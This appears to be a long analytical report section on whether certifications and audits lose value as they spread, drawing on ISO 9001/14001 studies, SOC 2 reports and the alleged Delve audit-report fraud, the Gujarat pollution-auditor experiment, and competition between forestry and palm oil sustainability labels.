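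V × (1 − p) > cost of reforming − cost of pretending

The left-hand side is what the firm expects to lose by getting caught. Growth tends to raise V, because a certificate is worth more once buyers refuse to deal with uncertified firms. At first, this attracts firms that only pretend to comply. But if auditors catch enough of them, a further rise in V makes reform the better choice, and late joiners may then be companies that have improved in order to join. The model therefore predicts that growth will bring in weak firms where pretending is cheap and audits are easy to pass, but not in every case.

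ISO certification raises p, because a company that fails stage 2 can normally correct the problem or apply again, perhaps to another certifier. At least one effect that the model leaves out works in the opposite direction, because a company may start out pretending and then find the procedures useful.

### Are late adopters weaker?

Much of this research is on Greek companies. Among small and medium-sized Greek firms certified to ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and a health and safety standard, later adopters were more likely to have adopted the standards under pressure or because others had, and less likely to commit fully to the requirements. This is what we would expect if the premise is true, and it matches the record of the late joiners in the Climate Challenge. Unlike those utilities, the Greek firms had all passed audits, so the audits did not keep out every half-hearted applicant.

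But a company's commitment is hard to measure from outside, and firms that hold three certificates are not typical. The finding also doesn't show whether the late adopters' products or emissions were worse, or by how much.

A larger comparison gives reason to doubt that certified firms were ever a select group. *Adoption of a quality assurance scheme and its effect on firm performance* (2010) analysed 143 Greek firms in manufacturing and services. Those that adopted ISO 9000 were larger than the others but less profitable and more heavily in debt. Five to six years after adoption, the standard had made no significant difference to their profitability. Low profits don't mean poor quality control, and a struggling company may seek a certificate because it needs customers. Still, these firms' accounts did not support buyers' taking the certificate as a sign of a well-run business.

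Much of the research attributes differences in results to companies' motives for certifying rather than to when they certified. Tsiotras (2002) studied 85 large Greek companies and found that their true reasons for seeking ISO 9000 strongly affected their later performance and how much they gained from the standard. Studies in other countries have also repeatedly found that companies that wanted to improve their own work reported more benefit than those responding to customers. External reasons did no harm when companies also had an internal one.

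Nearly all of this evidence comes from managers describing their own companies. *A longitudinal study of the ISO 9000 (1994) series' contribution towards TQM*, another Greek project, began with a survey in which certified firms reported significant improvement in all eight areas it covered. A manager who pushed for the certificate has reason to remember both good motives and good results, and that alone could produce a link between the two.

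Even if the link is real, growth can still weaken the certificate as evidence. Suppose that motive alone determines how likely a firm is to pretend to comply. A firm that joined early because its main customer insisted would then be as likely to pretend as one that joined late for the same reason. But if growth increases the proportion of firms that join for that reason, the average certificate still becomes less informative. Motive would explain how growth weakens the certificate. The year of a supplier's first certificate would be only a rough guide for a buyer, and asking what the firm uses the system for might be a better one.

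External pressure from customers can also help. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China about how far they used the standard's procedures in daily work. Firms implemented it more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and could be expected to punish a failure. So the doubts about Chinese certificates need not apply equally to all of them, and a supplier may follow the standard more closely for a buyer that visits than for one that asks only for a copy of the certificate. This supports the premise that certificates lose value when relying parties stop reading them, but not the idea that late joiners are bad in themselves.

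### How companies get ready for an audit

Boiral (2012), in *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?*, used 60 interviews with people involved in certification to study how companies prepare for audits and pass them. He compares the companies to students, some of whom want to learn while others want the diploma. Many companies in the second group cram for the audit. They update their documents shortly before the auditor comes, remind staff of the procedures and become lax again afterwards. They know when to start preparing because certifiers agree the dates with them in advance.

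Interviews of this kind are good evidence that paper compliance happens and of how it works. They can't show how common it is, because the people who agree to talk don't come from a random sample of certified companies. They also can't show whether it became more common as ISO certificates spread, since cramming would have been just as possible in 1993.

A pass can still have some value as evidence. A firm that calibrates its instruments only in the week before the audit has at least calibrated them once that year, and some uncertified competitors may never do it. Whether a pass should raise a buyer's estimate of a firm depends on how the firm compares with those competitors, and it can compare well even if it falls far short of its own procedures.

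### Thorough and superficial use of ISO 14001

Environmental management is a better subject for research, because regulators in many countries collect emissions data that don't depend on managers' opinions. The average results are mixed. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms during the economic crisis, cites several other studies in which certified firms did not always improve their environmental performance.

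One reason for the disagreement may be that the average mixes two kinds of firm. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, separated certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard. Facilities that had implemented it thoroughly performed better environmentally after certification than those that had not. A buyer who saw only the certificate could not have told the two groups apart.

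This is stronger evidence of paper compliance than a finding that certified firms do no better on average, because it links neglect of the procedures to the result. If ISO 14001 had no effect, following it closely should make no difference. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because a well-managed facility may both follow the procedures and pollute less, and would have polluted less even without the standard.

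The Greek study of the crisis found that internal motivation influenced whether firms implemented ISO 14001 in earnest, as it had for ISO 9000. External pressure also had an influence, but the study suggests that the relationship may not be linear, so more pressure would not always push firms in the same direction. That would fit the signalling model, in which a more valuable certificate first attracts firms that only pretend to comply and then, if the checks are good enough, deters them. The model's figures are invented, though, and one country in a severe recession is weak evidence for a general rule.

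### Evidence that certified firms do better

The best case for ISO 9001 comes from California. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies, comparing each adopter with similar non-adopters. Matching is meant to account for larger or faster-growing firms being more likely to get certified. After adopting the standard, companies were far less likely to go out of business than their matches. Among surviving companies, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not.

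*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* supports the same conclusion. It tracked every publicly traded American manufacturer with a certificate between 1987 and 1997. The firms' financial performance improved after they decided to seek their first certificate, though the size and timing of the improvement depended on which uncertified firms they were compared with.

Matching cannot remove every difference between firms. Well-managed companies may be more likely both to adopt ISO 9001 and to survive, and no database records how well a company is managed. This matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a certificate, because it wants to know what effect the certificate will have. It matters less to a relying party, such as a buyer who needs parts for the next ten years. If certified suppliers survive more often, the certificate is useful evidence for that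 buyer, whether or not it causes the difference.

The buyer has learnt about the supplier's survival, however, not about its brakes. Certified firms may grow because the certificate lets them sell to customers who insist on it. *The effects of adopting internationals standards*, a World Bank review, lists studies from Spain, South Korea and the United States that link various certificates to higher sales. One of them, Terlaak and King (2006), found that growth was larger where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers for themselves. This is what one would expect if buyers use the certificate as a signal, but it shows only that they believed the certificate, not that they were right to believe it.

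These results are hard to reconcile with the view that ISO certificates are empty, and they should count for more than surveys of motives because they don't depend on what managers say. But they don't test whether the certificates lost value as more firms adopted the standards. The manufacturers in the study of financial performance were all early adopters by today's standards, since fewer than a quarter of a million certificates existed worldwide at the end of 1997. The result could be strong for them and weak for firms that joined fifteen years later. Levine and Toffel compare certified firms with uncertified ones, so their study doesn't answer that question either.

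### What auditors have time to check

The studies of motives, profits and emissions all examine the companies. None included a second audit to find what the first had missed, so a weak late adopter in this research might have deceived a careful auditor or had an auditor who did not check.

The rules on audit time at least indicate how much auditors can check. The International Accreditation Forum's MD 5 sets a starting figure based on the number of people working under the management system. For a quality system covering 86 to 125 people, the first audit should take seven auditor-days, including both stages. Each surveillance audit takes about a third of that, and recertification about two thirds. If the brake maker has 100 staff, auditors therefore spend roughly twelve auditor-days on it in the first three years. For a company with 1,000 staff, ten times as many, the first audit takes thirteen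 auditor-days, which is less than twice as long.

The certifier may adjust these figures to suit the client, for example if the work is simple and repetitive, but may not cut them by more than 30%. This gives certifiers some room to compete on price, since one that applies the full reduction can quote the brake maker for just under five days instead of seven. The table's figures don't depend on how many other companies are certified, so growth does not automatically reduce the time each one gets. It could do so indirectly if more certifiers competed and each looked harder for reasons to reduce the time.

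How an auditor spends the seven days also matters. They can spend them in a meeting room with the procedures or beside the test rig, and this choice became more important with the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, which left fewer documents to read.

Researchers can use government inspections to check practice without relying on the certifier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug and medical device plants under its own rules, whether or not they hold an ISO 9001 certificate, and records where they depart from required practice. By comparing findings from before certification, soon after it and some years later, researchers could tell whether poor practice reflects weak applicants or lax audits. They could also detect whether plants become less careful once certified, which could happen to early and late adopters alike.

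Plants under FDA supervision are unusual because they face legal penalties for the same kinds of failure that an ISO auditor looks for. Those penalties probably narrow the gap between certified and uncertified plants. In a trade with no regulator, poor firms can fall further behind, and buyers have more need of a certificate that separates good firms from poor ones.

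## Auditors paid by the companies they check: SOC 2 reports

When a company runs its payroll on another firm's software, it hands over data it can no longer protect itself. In the United States, it often asks the software firm for a SOC 2 report before signing. An accountant writes the report, but the software firm chooses the accountant and pays the fee. This market is a good test of two of the premises: that buyers stop reading a document once every supplier has one, and that auditors who compete on price and speed check less. Price competition among SOC 2 auditors is unusually visible, and in late 2025 hundreds of normally confidential reports leaked.

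### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

SOC 2 grew out of a rule for auditors of financial statements. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70). If a manufacturer paid its staff through an outside payroll firm, the manufacturer's auditor needed to know whether the payroll figures were reliable. Under SAS 70, one accountant could examine the payroll firm and report to the auditors of all its clients.

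Those reports dealt with financial records and were written for other accountants. As companies moved more of their data to outside suppliers, buyers started asking for SAS 70 reports as proof of security too. Some suppliers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certificate existed and SAS 70 set no security requirements. So even before SOC 2 existed, some buyers were accepting a report without checking what it covered.

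The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011. SOC 1 kept the old purpose, while SOC 2 gave buyers a report on security, with the option of adding availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant judges the company against a published list, the Trust Services Criteria, which includes, for example, restricting access to the company's systems. To meet the criteria, each company designs its own controls, such as having a manager approve every new account, so two companies with quite different controls can get clean reports.

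### What the report contains

| Part of the report | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | The accountant | Whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria, with any reservations |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the description is accurate |
| System description | The company | Its services, its technology and its security measures |
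| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the accountant writes the rest | How the accountant tested each control and what went wrong |
| Other information | The company, if it wishes | For example, its explanation of a failed test |

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

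Suppose the payroll software firm promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant checks that the firm has a suitable procedure. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the accountant gets a list of everyone who left in those months, picks some of them and compares the day each left with the day the firm closed their account. A firm that wrote its procedure in the last week of June could pass the first examination but would probably fail the second. A Type 2 report is therefore stronger evidence, and it is harder to get through the kind of cramming Boiral found at ISO-certified companies.

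How much stronger depends on the sample. If a control fails in a share *f* of cases and the accountant checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the firm misses its deadline for one leaver in ten, an accountant who checks 25 leavers has a 93% chance of noticing, compared with 41% for one who checks five. The criteria set no sample size, and a buyer who reads only the opinion on the first pages won't learn how many leavers the accountant checked. The length of the period matters too, because three months may include few leavers to check and no security incidents. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), stressed that a report covers only specific controls during a limited period.

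### How competition can thin an audit

If the payroll software firm is new, it might need a report quickly to close a sale. It might search online and find a vendor of compliance software, which collects evidence for audits. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, reports that dozens of these vendors now exist and that they dominate the search results. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report. Some refer their customers to accountants or maintain networks of accounting firms, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations.

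An accountant who gets referrals from a vendor has more reason to please the vendor than any one client, because annoying the vendor may lose the accountant every client it would have sent. ACCREDIA's recommendations raise the same concern about ISO certifiers that get much of their revenue through a single consultancy.

The vendor may also have set the deadline already. Some vendors advertise results within weeks or even hours, so the client expects a report by a certain date before any accountant has looked at its systems. The vendor then supplies templates for the policies and the risk assessment. Its other customers use the same templates, so the accountant sees much the same file each time and can get through it fastest by reusing the tests from the last client.

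The criteria stay the same throughout. The accountant saves time by taking smaller samples, or by asking staff whether a control works instead of looking at the records. As an invented example, if an accountant charges $150 an hour and checks 60 controls, a $15,000 fee pays for 100 minutes per control and a $3,000 fee pays for 20. ISO certifiers may not cut the standard audit time by more than 30%, but the AICPA sets no minimum hours for a SOC 2 examination.

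A small firm that works this way can sign many reports. The marketing for some referrals alludes to thousands a year. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a firm are identical except for the client's logo.

O'Brien and the other accountants quoted in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap providers. Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, complained of intense pressure on mid-sized firms' fees. The accountants also gave no count of bad reports. Their account is plausible, partly because Bennett and colleagues measured something similar at New York's garages, but it doesn't show how many SOC 2 audits have become less thorough.

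### The Delve case

According to Inc., an anonymous writer accused Delve, a compliance software vendor, on 18 March 2026 of generating fraudulent audit reports. Two MIT dropouts had founded Delve in 2023, and it had quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver and says their employer is a former Delve customer, worked from draft reports linked to a Delve spreadsheet that had been public.

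In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, most of them drafts. In 493 of the reports, the description of the company's system contained the same sentence about security software on staff devices. This became the best-known figure in the case, but other evidence is stronger. Delve replied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that many customers adopt a standard set of controls, so similar wording is to be expected. That is a reasonable answer for this sentence, since many companies do use security software in the same way.

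That answer is much weaker for the test results, which the accountant is supposed to write. The leak included 259 Type 2 reports. According to DeepDelver, all 259 recorded that nobody could test the control on security incidents because no incident had occurred, and all 259 left out the same word. All of them also recorded that no customer had left during the period and that there had been no significant staff changes. If each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be less than one in 500,000.

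DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and the results, although the customer had not yet supplied its signature, a description of itself or a network diagram. The drafts show only a bad habit if accountants then tested the controls and replaced the stock results, but the results were worthless if accountants signed them unchanged. DeepDelver compared drafts with published final reports and found that only the auditor's digital signature was new, but gives just two companies as examples. Someone with access to more of the final reports could check whether accountants signed those unchanged too.

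Delve denied the accusations. It said that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and form their own opinions, and that customers can choose an auditor from outside its network. It described the ready-made board minutes on its platform as templates for customers to edit, while DeepDelver called them fake evidence of meetings that never happened.

Two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. He announced free re-audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network and a halt to any automation that interacts with audit workflows. The halt suggests that some of Delve's automation was involved in the auditors' part of the process. Kaushik still denied fraud and blamed a cyberattack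 by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, but even if that is true, it doesn't explain the identical test results.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually accepted $6,000 for a package that also included certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard, and a 200-hour attempt to break into the customer's systems. DeepDelver reported that a director of a certifier Delve used then offered the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits together for under $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 hours of work on the two audits. The cheapest pollution audits in Gujarat were also priced too low to cover the work.

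Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a plaintiff in a federal lawsuit in Texas named Delve as a co-defendant in April 2026 over a data breach at Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court, regulator or state accountancy board, so the central claims against Delve and its auditors remain allegations.

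If the allegations against Delve are true, audit opinions were written in advance and rested on no audit at all, which is worse than a thin audit. Hundreds of reports would also have gone to customers without anyone in the profession publicly raising an alarm. But the allegations concern one vendor and are little evidence about the others. Delve, which had more than 1,700 customers by its own count, also grew during a boom in automation, so the case can't show whether wide adoption of SOC 2 was to blame.

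### Whether buyers read the reports

DeepDelver's sales provide some of the better evidence on the second premise. Quite a few large customers never opened the report or looked at the company's security page. Others sent long questionnaires and asked to see the risk assessment and the results of the break-in test, which had never taken place, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals as a result. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve-linked documents when vetting suppliers. However, a company may read a report carefully and still accept it.

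A few careful buyers may be enough to keep audits thorough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supplier makes $500,000 a year in profit from customers who ask for its report, and that a thorough audit costs $20,000 more than a lax one. The thorough audit is worth buying if the lax one would lose the supplier more than 4% of that profit. So the second premise doesn't follow just because most buyers ignore reports. The remaining buyers must also be very few, or unable to recognise a lax report.

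The second possibility is more worrying because a copied report can look good on its own. Suppliers usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so a small buyer may see only one from a given accountant and have nothing to compare it with. A large company with hundreds of suppliers could compare several reports from the same accountant.

Some faults are visible in a single report. DeepDelver describes a company that claimed its report covered all five subjects, from security to privacy, but the accountant had tested only the security controls. A buyer could have discovered this by comparing the description with the list of tests. Jeff Cook, another member of the AICPA working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that a report is worthless to the supplier if a business partner rejects it.

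Some of buyers' inattention to SOC 2 reports may be an old habit rather than an effect of wider adoption, because buyers were already misusing SAS 70 reports before SOC 2 replaced them. To tell whether inattention has grown, a researcher would need to know how many buyers open the reports now and how many did when few suppliers had one.

### What the accounting profession has done

The AICPA's main tool for overseeing auditors is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work, normally every three years. In May 2026 it sent peer reviewers an alert about SOC 2. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who finds unreasonable timelines or other warning signs may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners in the firm and check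 them for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and test procedures.

If the reviewer concludes that the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the engagements count as "nonconforming", meaning that they materially breached professional standards. The firm is then more likely to get a poor peer review report and may have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews at firms with SOC 2 clients and help them choose which engagements to examine. Those firms will also still face closer scrutiny under an older programme, in which a specialist re-examines the peer reviewer's work.

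In the autumn, the AICPA proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes a draft that would merge overlapping criteria, delete unnecessary ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees a gap. It also adds points of focus on AI, such as data poisoning, which is tampering with the data that a model learns from. Points of focus are prompts for judging whether a company meets a criterion, and a company doesn't have to satisfy each one. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November, O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported a second proposal, on how companies describe their systems in the reports.

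| Measure | Status | What it could strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing about five engagements | In the May 2026 alert to reviewers | Applied checking |
| Help for reviewers and closer oversight | Planned from June 2026 | Applied checking |
| New Trust Services Criteria | Open for comment | Written demand |
| New rules for system descriptions | Proposed in November 2026 | Written demand, and possibly how easily buyers can use the report |

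Comparing engagements best fits the problem that accountants described in February, because only someone with several files can see that they are copies. But a firm that signs thousands of reports a year could issue many of them between reviews. Reviewers also work from the accountant's files and don't repeat the tests with the client, so a firm that varied its wording and sample sizes might pass even if nobody had examined the samples.

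The new criteria would do little about thin audits, because an accountant who copies results from a template can switch to one updated for the new criteria. A wider revision of the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern how accountants do this kind of work, would take effect in June 2029 at the earliest, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge. Buyers might find that useful, but it would be another badge they could accept without reading what it covers. None of these measures changes who chooses and pays the auditor, and accounting firms also choose and pay their own peer reviewers.

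### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

For half of the plants in the Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, so a plant could no longer choose its auditor or reward a favourable report. They also had some of the auditors' readings repeated. The fee was well above what plants had usually paid, so auditors could afford to take the readings.

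Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also bunched just under the limit. The new system removed most of the false passes, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts in pollution that followed.

The Delve case can't provide evidence of this kind. A scandal comes to light because something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often audits go right. It also doesn't show whether the payment system or a few dishonest people caused the failure. The Gujarat experiment assigned plants to the two groups at random, and engineers measured the actual pollution in both. The auditors' character can't fully explain the results, since auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully for the plants that did not pay them.

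The experiment is a limited guide to SOC 2. It combined several changes, so the effect may have come more from the repeat measurements or the higher fee than from the central pool. Repeat measurements are also harder to apply to SOC 2, because an engineer can measure smoke again within a few weeks, but an accountant can't easily check later whether a company closed accounts promptly last spring. The experiment supports the claim that auditors slant their reports when the client chooses and pays them. Because the audits were compulsory, it doesn't support the claim that the slanting gets worse as a standard spreads.

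SOC 2 has only one of the changes made in Gujarat, the repeat checks, and only partially, through peer review. To follow Gujarat more closely, large buyers or insurers might fund a pool and assign accountants from it. Even without a pool, buyers could pay a second accountant to re-test a random sample of controls soon after the first finishes, while the records are fresh.

### Whether automation makes audits cheaper without making them worse

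Software vendors reply, with some justification, that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. The accountants who criticise them agree that the tools can help. An accountant can use them to collect data directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots.

Automation of this kind could make an audit both cheaper and better, so a low fee doesn't prove that an audit is bad. An accountant checking by hand might look at 25 laptops out of 500 to see whether they are encrypted. Software can check all 500 every day. If five are unencrypted, the accountant's sample will miss all five more than three times in four, while working software will find them.

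The benefit depends on the evidence coming from the system itself. A template for board minutes also saves time, but it produces a document whether or not the board met. DeepDelver claimed that most of Delve's connections to other software were only forms for uploading screenshots. Delve replied that it had more than 120 automated integrations, and Kaushik later pointed to more than 600 automated tests. A buyer can't tell from the word "automated" which description is more accurate.

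In the earlier signalling example, a certificate was worth $150,000 and a poor firm had a 50% chance of passing by pretending. The firm did slightly better to spend $100,000 on reform than $30,000 on paperwork. If templates cut the cost of the paperwork to $10,000, pretending becomes better, with an average gain of $65,000 against $50,000. But if software also cuts the cost of reform to $70,000, reforming is better again, with a gain of $80,000. So the effect of automation depends partly on whether it cuts the cost of real security by more than the cost of appearing secure. It also depends on whether accountants use the time they save to test more or only to lower their prices.

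### Missing data on SOC 2

No public register lists SOC 2 reports the way CertSearch lists accredited ISO certificates, so an outsider can't work out what share of software companies have a report, how many reports each accounting firm signs or how often accountants express reservations. Audit fees and hours are private too. Without these figures, nobody outside the profession can check whether audits became shorter as more companies bought them.

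The most useful missing number is the rate at which accountants pass controls that don't work. Counting data breaches is a poor substitute because a company with good controls can still suffer a breach, and large companies attract more attacks and are more likely to have a report. Repeat tests like those in Gujarat would be better, but researchers would need to study automated and manual audits separately, because automation software spread alongside SOC 2.

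The AICPA could provide a first estimate without an experiment. Its peer reviewers already judge whether SOC 2 engagements conform to professional standards, and its staff planned to follow those reviews more closely from June 2026. If the AICPA published the share of nonconforming engagements with the number of reports each firm signs, buyers could see whether the busiest firms do worse work.

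## Rewriting a standard to win or keep members: timber, palm oil and coffee

ISO 9001 is a poor test of the idea that owners soften their standards to grow, because it has no close rival. A brake maker whose customers insist on ISO 9001 can look for a more lenient certifier, but it must still be certified to the same standard. Timber companies, palm oil growers and coffee farmers can often choose between labels with different requirements, so the owner of a demanding label has more to lose by staying strict.

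### Competition between labels

Suppose one timber label limits clear-cuts (areas where loggers fell every tree) to 10 hectares and another allows 50. If buyers pay the same for timber with either label, a timber company will probably join the less strict one. The owner of the stricter label can then settle for fewer members, relax its limit or persuade buyers to insist on its label.

Lambin and Thorlakson (2018), in *Sustainability Standards*, explain that in the United States LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings, gave credit only for timber with the FSC label. This helped FSC compete with labels that the industry found more acceptable.

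Researchers disagree about how competition between standards usually affects them. Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024), in *Ratcheting up private standards by exploiting coopetition*, found evidence in earlier studies for nearly every possible outcome: rival labels have raised each other's standards, settled into separate niches, blocked improvements, weakened their requirements to compete, and converged on a middle level. Lambin and Thorlakson associate competition with stronger standards in forestry but weak ones in coffee and biofuels. The European Commission accepted 17 voluntary schemes as proof that a biofuel complied with its renewable energy rules, so a producer gained nothing from the Commission by choosing a stricter one, and many of the schemes required little more than the minimum for access to the market.

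Many producers hold several certificates and sell each batch under whichever label brings the highest price that day. A strict label can therefore lose sales without losing members.

### Why a producer might choose a tougher certifier

Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice formally in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades buyers more. Their main example is a company that wants a standards body to endorse its technology, but much of the reasoning also applies to a farmer choosing a label.

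Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a simple version. A buyer's benefit from the product is

U = a + b + c

where *a* is the strength that everybody can see, *b* is hidden quality and *c* is any concession the producer makes, such as a lower price. The model then has three steps:

1. The producer chooses a certifier and a concession.
2. The certifier discovers *b* and decides whether to endorse the product. It endorses if a + b + c + απ is at least zero, where π is the producer's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A higher α makes the certifier more lenient.
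3. Buyers, who know how lenient the certifier is, buy if they expect U to be at least zero.

In an example with invented figures, hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere between –10 and 10, and the producer makes no concession. If the certifier endorses every product above a cut-off, buyers expect an endorsed product's hidden quality to be halfway between the cut-off and 10.

| Visible strength (a) | Lowest cut-off that still persuades buyers | Chance of endorsement |
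|---|---|---|
| –1 | –8 | 90% |
| –4 | –2 | 60% |
| –7 | 4 | 30% |

The producer with a visible strength of –4 could go to a certifier with a cut-off of –8 and pass 90% of the time. But buyers would expect a benefit of –3 (–4 plus an average hidden quality of 1) and wouldn't buy. So the producer has to use a tougher certifier or offer a concession worth 3. A producer with a better reputation can use the lenient certifier and still sell.

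So a lenient label doesn't automatically displace a strict one, but this result depends on step 3, in which buyers know how strict each certifier is. If buyers check only whether a product has some certificate, every producer should choose the most lenient label. The premise that owners soften their texts therefore depends partly on the premise that relying parties stop reading.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 bodies that set technology standards. Those that favoured the owners of a technology required fewer concessions from them, such as free use of their patents, and the pattern was stronger where a body had many competitors. That matches the model, in which the pattern may not hold when there are few certifiers, because a lenient certifier may need to demand large concessions before buyers will believe it. But the sample included only surviving bodies, and patent rules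 are at best indirect evidence about coffee standards.

A certifier without rivals may not want to be as strict as possible. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a single certifier whose profit first rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy improves. Greater accuracy attracts good sellers, but too much deters bad ones, who also pay fees.

### Three kinds of strictness in American forestry

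Whether competition has weakened a standard depends on the kind of strictness a researcher measures. Judge-Lord and colleagues measure three kinds: scope (whether a standard addresses an issue), prescriptiveness (whether it sets a firm requirement) and performance level (how demanding that requirement is).

A revision can make a standard stricter in one way and weaker in another. For example, the standard's owner could replace advice to leave 30 metres of trees along streams with a firm rule to leave 10. Campaigners and companies could then each cite the part of the change that supports their view of it.

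The two American programmes they compared were FSC, which environmental groups founded, and the industry-backed Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). Together the programmes covered about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland. Across the 48 issues the team coded, neither programme's scope changed much from 2008 to 2016, although both started to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC changed more, which widened the gap between them.

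In 2016, for example, SFI and FSC both addressed old-growth forest. SFI required companies to support conservation programmes but not to identify or restore old growth on their own land. FSC prohibited companies from harvesting the old trees left from earlier forests. The two would score equally here in a count of issues covered, although FSC's rule is likely to cost a company much more.

These results count against the fourth premise. FSC had a cheaper rival throughout the period and still added requirements that were likely to cost its members money. SFI also added requirements, but they were less likely to be costly. LEED's preference for FSC timber may help explain why FSC could be stricter, but Judge-Lord and colleagues compared the standards' texts and did not test why they changed.

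The growing gap still matters to a buyer who treats all certified timber alike. Each label required more in 2016 than in 2008, but "certified" covered a wider range of practice.

The comparison of performance levels is less complete. Most levels can only be described in words, so the team could not add them up into a score for each programme. The coding also leaves out auditing and enforcement, so it would not show whether FSC's auditors became more lenient as the text of its standard became stricter.

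Differences in the text of standards may not always change how forests are managed. Lambin and Thorlakson describe a study of forest inventories in Sweden, where FSC's main competitor is the more industry-friendly Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. The study found no difference between the two labels' results, and neither had increased the area set aside for conservation or the number of trees left standing after felling.

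### Palm oil: from a near-walkout to a ban on deforestation

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) owns the main international label for palm oil. Its members include growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. They vote on the text, which the RSPO reviews every five years. (An AI company can revise its own frontier safety framework without asking anyone to vote.)

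Members want different things from the standard. *Escaping the “Teenage” Years* (2018) sorted them by the problems they reported with sustainable palm oil. Members with well-known brands were more likely to want stricter rules, probably because a scandal would hurt them most. Members in the middle of the supply chain were more likely to find the standard too difficult, citing its cost and the trouble of securing enough certified oil.

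Growth could therefore make the standard stricter or looser. If most new members are supermarkets and makers of household brands, they may vote for stricter rules, whereas an influx of traders and refiners could have the opposite effect. The number of members alone would not show which was happening.

The main changes to the forest rules show both kinds of pressure:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
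| 2005 | The RSPO banned the clearing of primary forest |
| 2009 | A working group proposed emissions plans that would limit planting on forest and peat; growers nearly walked out |
| 2013 | Members adopted softer rules, such as planning to lower emissions and limiting planting on peat |
| 2018 | Members banned all new planting on peat and the clearing of a much wider range of forest |
| 2024 | Members adopted a new definition of the forests that growers must protect |

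The 2009 dispute fits the fourth premise well. Growers argued that the proposal went beyond what the RSPO was founded to do, and a palm oil label needs growers. Agreeing on a weaker version took four years.

RSPO members accepted a stricter version of the standard in 2018 with relatively little trouble. Jespersen and colleagues traced how this happened through documents and more than 160 interviews. Campaigners attacked the RSPO's rules as too weak to protect anyone's reputation, and leading companies began to compete by making their own promises to end deforestation. To keep those promises, the companies needed a way to decide what counted as forest. They helped develop the High Carbon Stock Approach, partly through contacts they had made in the RSPO. The approach uses satellite data to separate forest worth protecting from degraded land.

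By 2018 the RSPO faced competition from a stricter set of rules. Members that had already invested in the RSPO label had a reason to add the new method to the standard, and they presented it as consistent with the RSPO's original purpose. In this case competition made the written requirements stricter, because the companies that mattered most to the RSPO were worried about looking lax.

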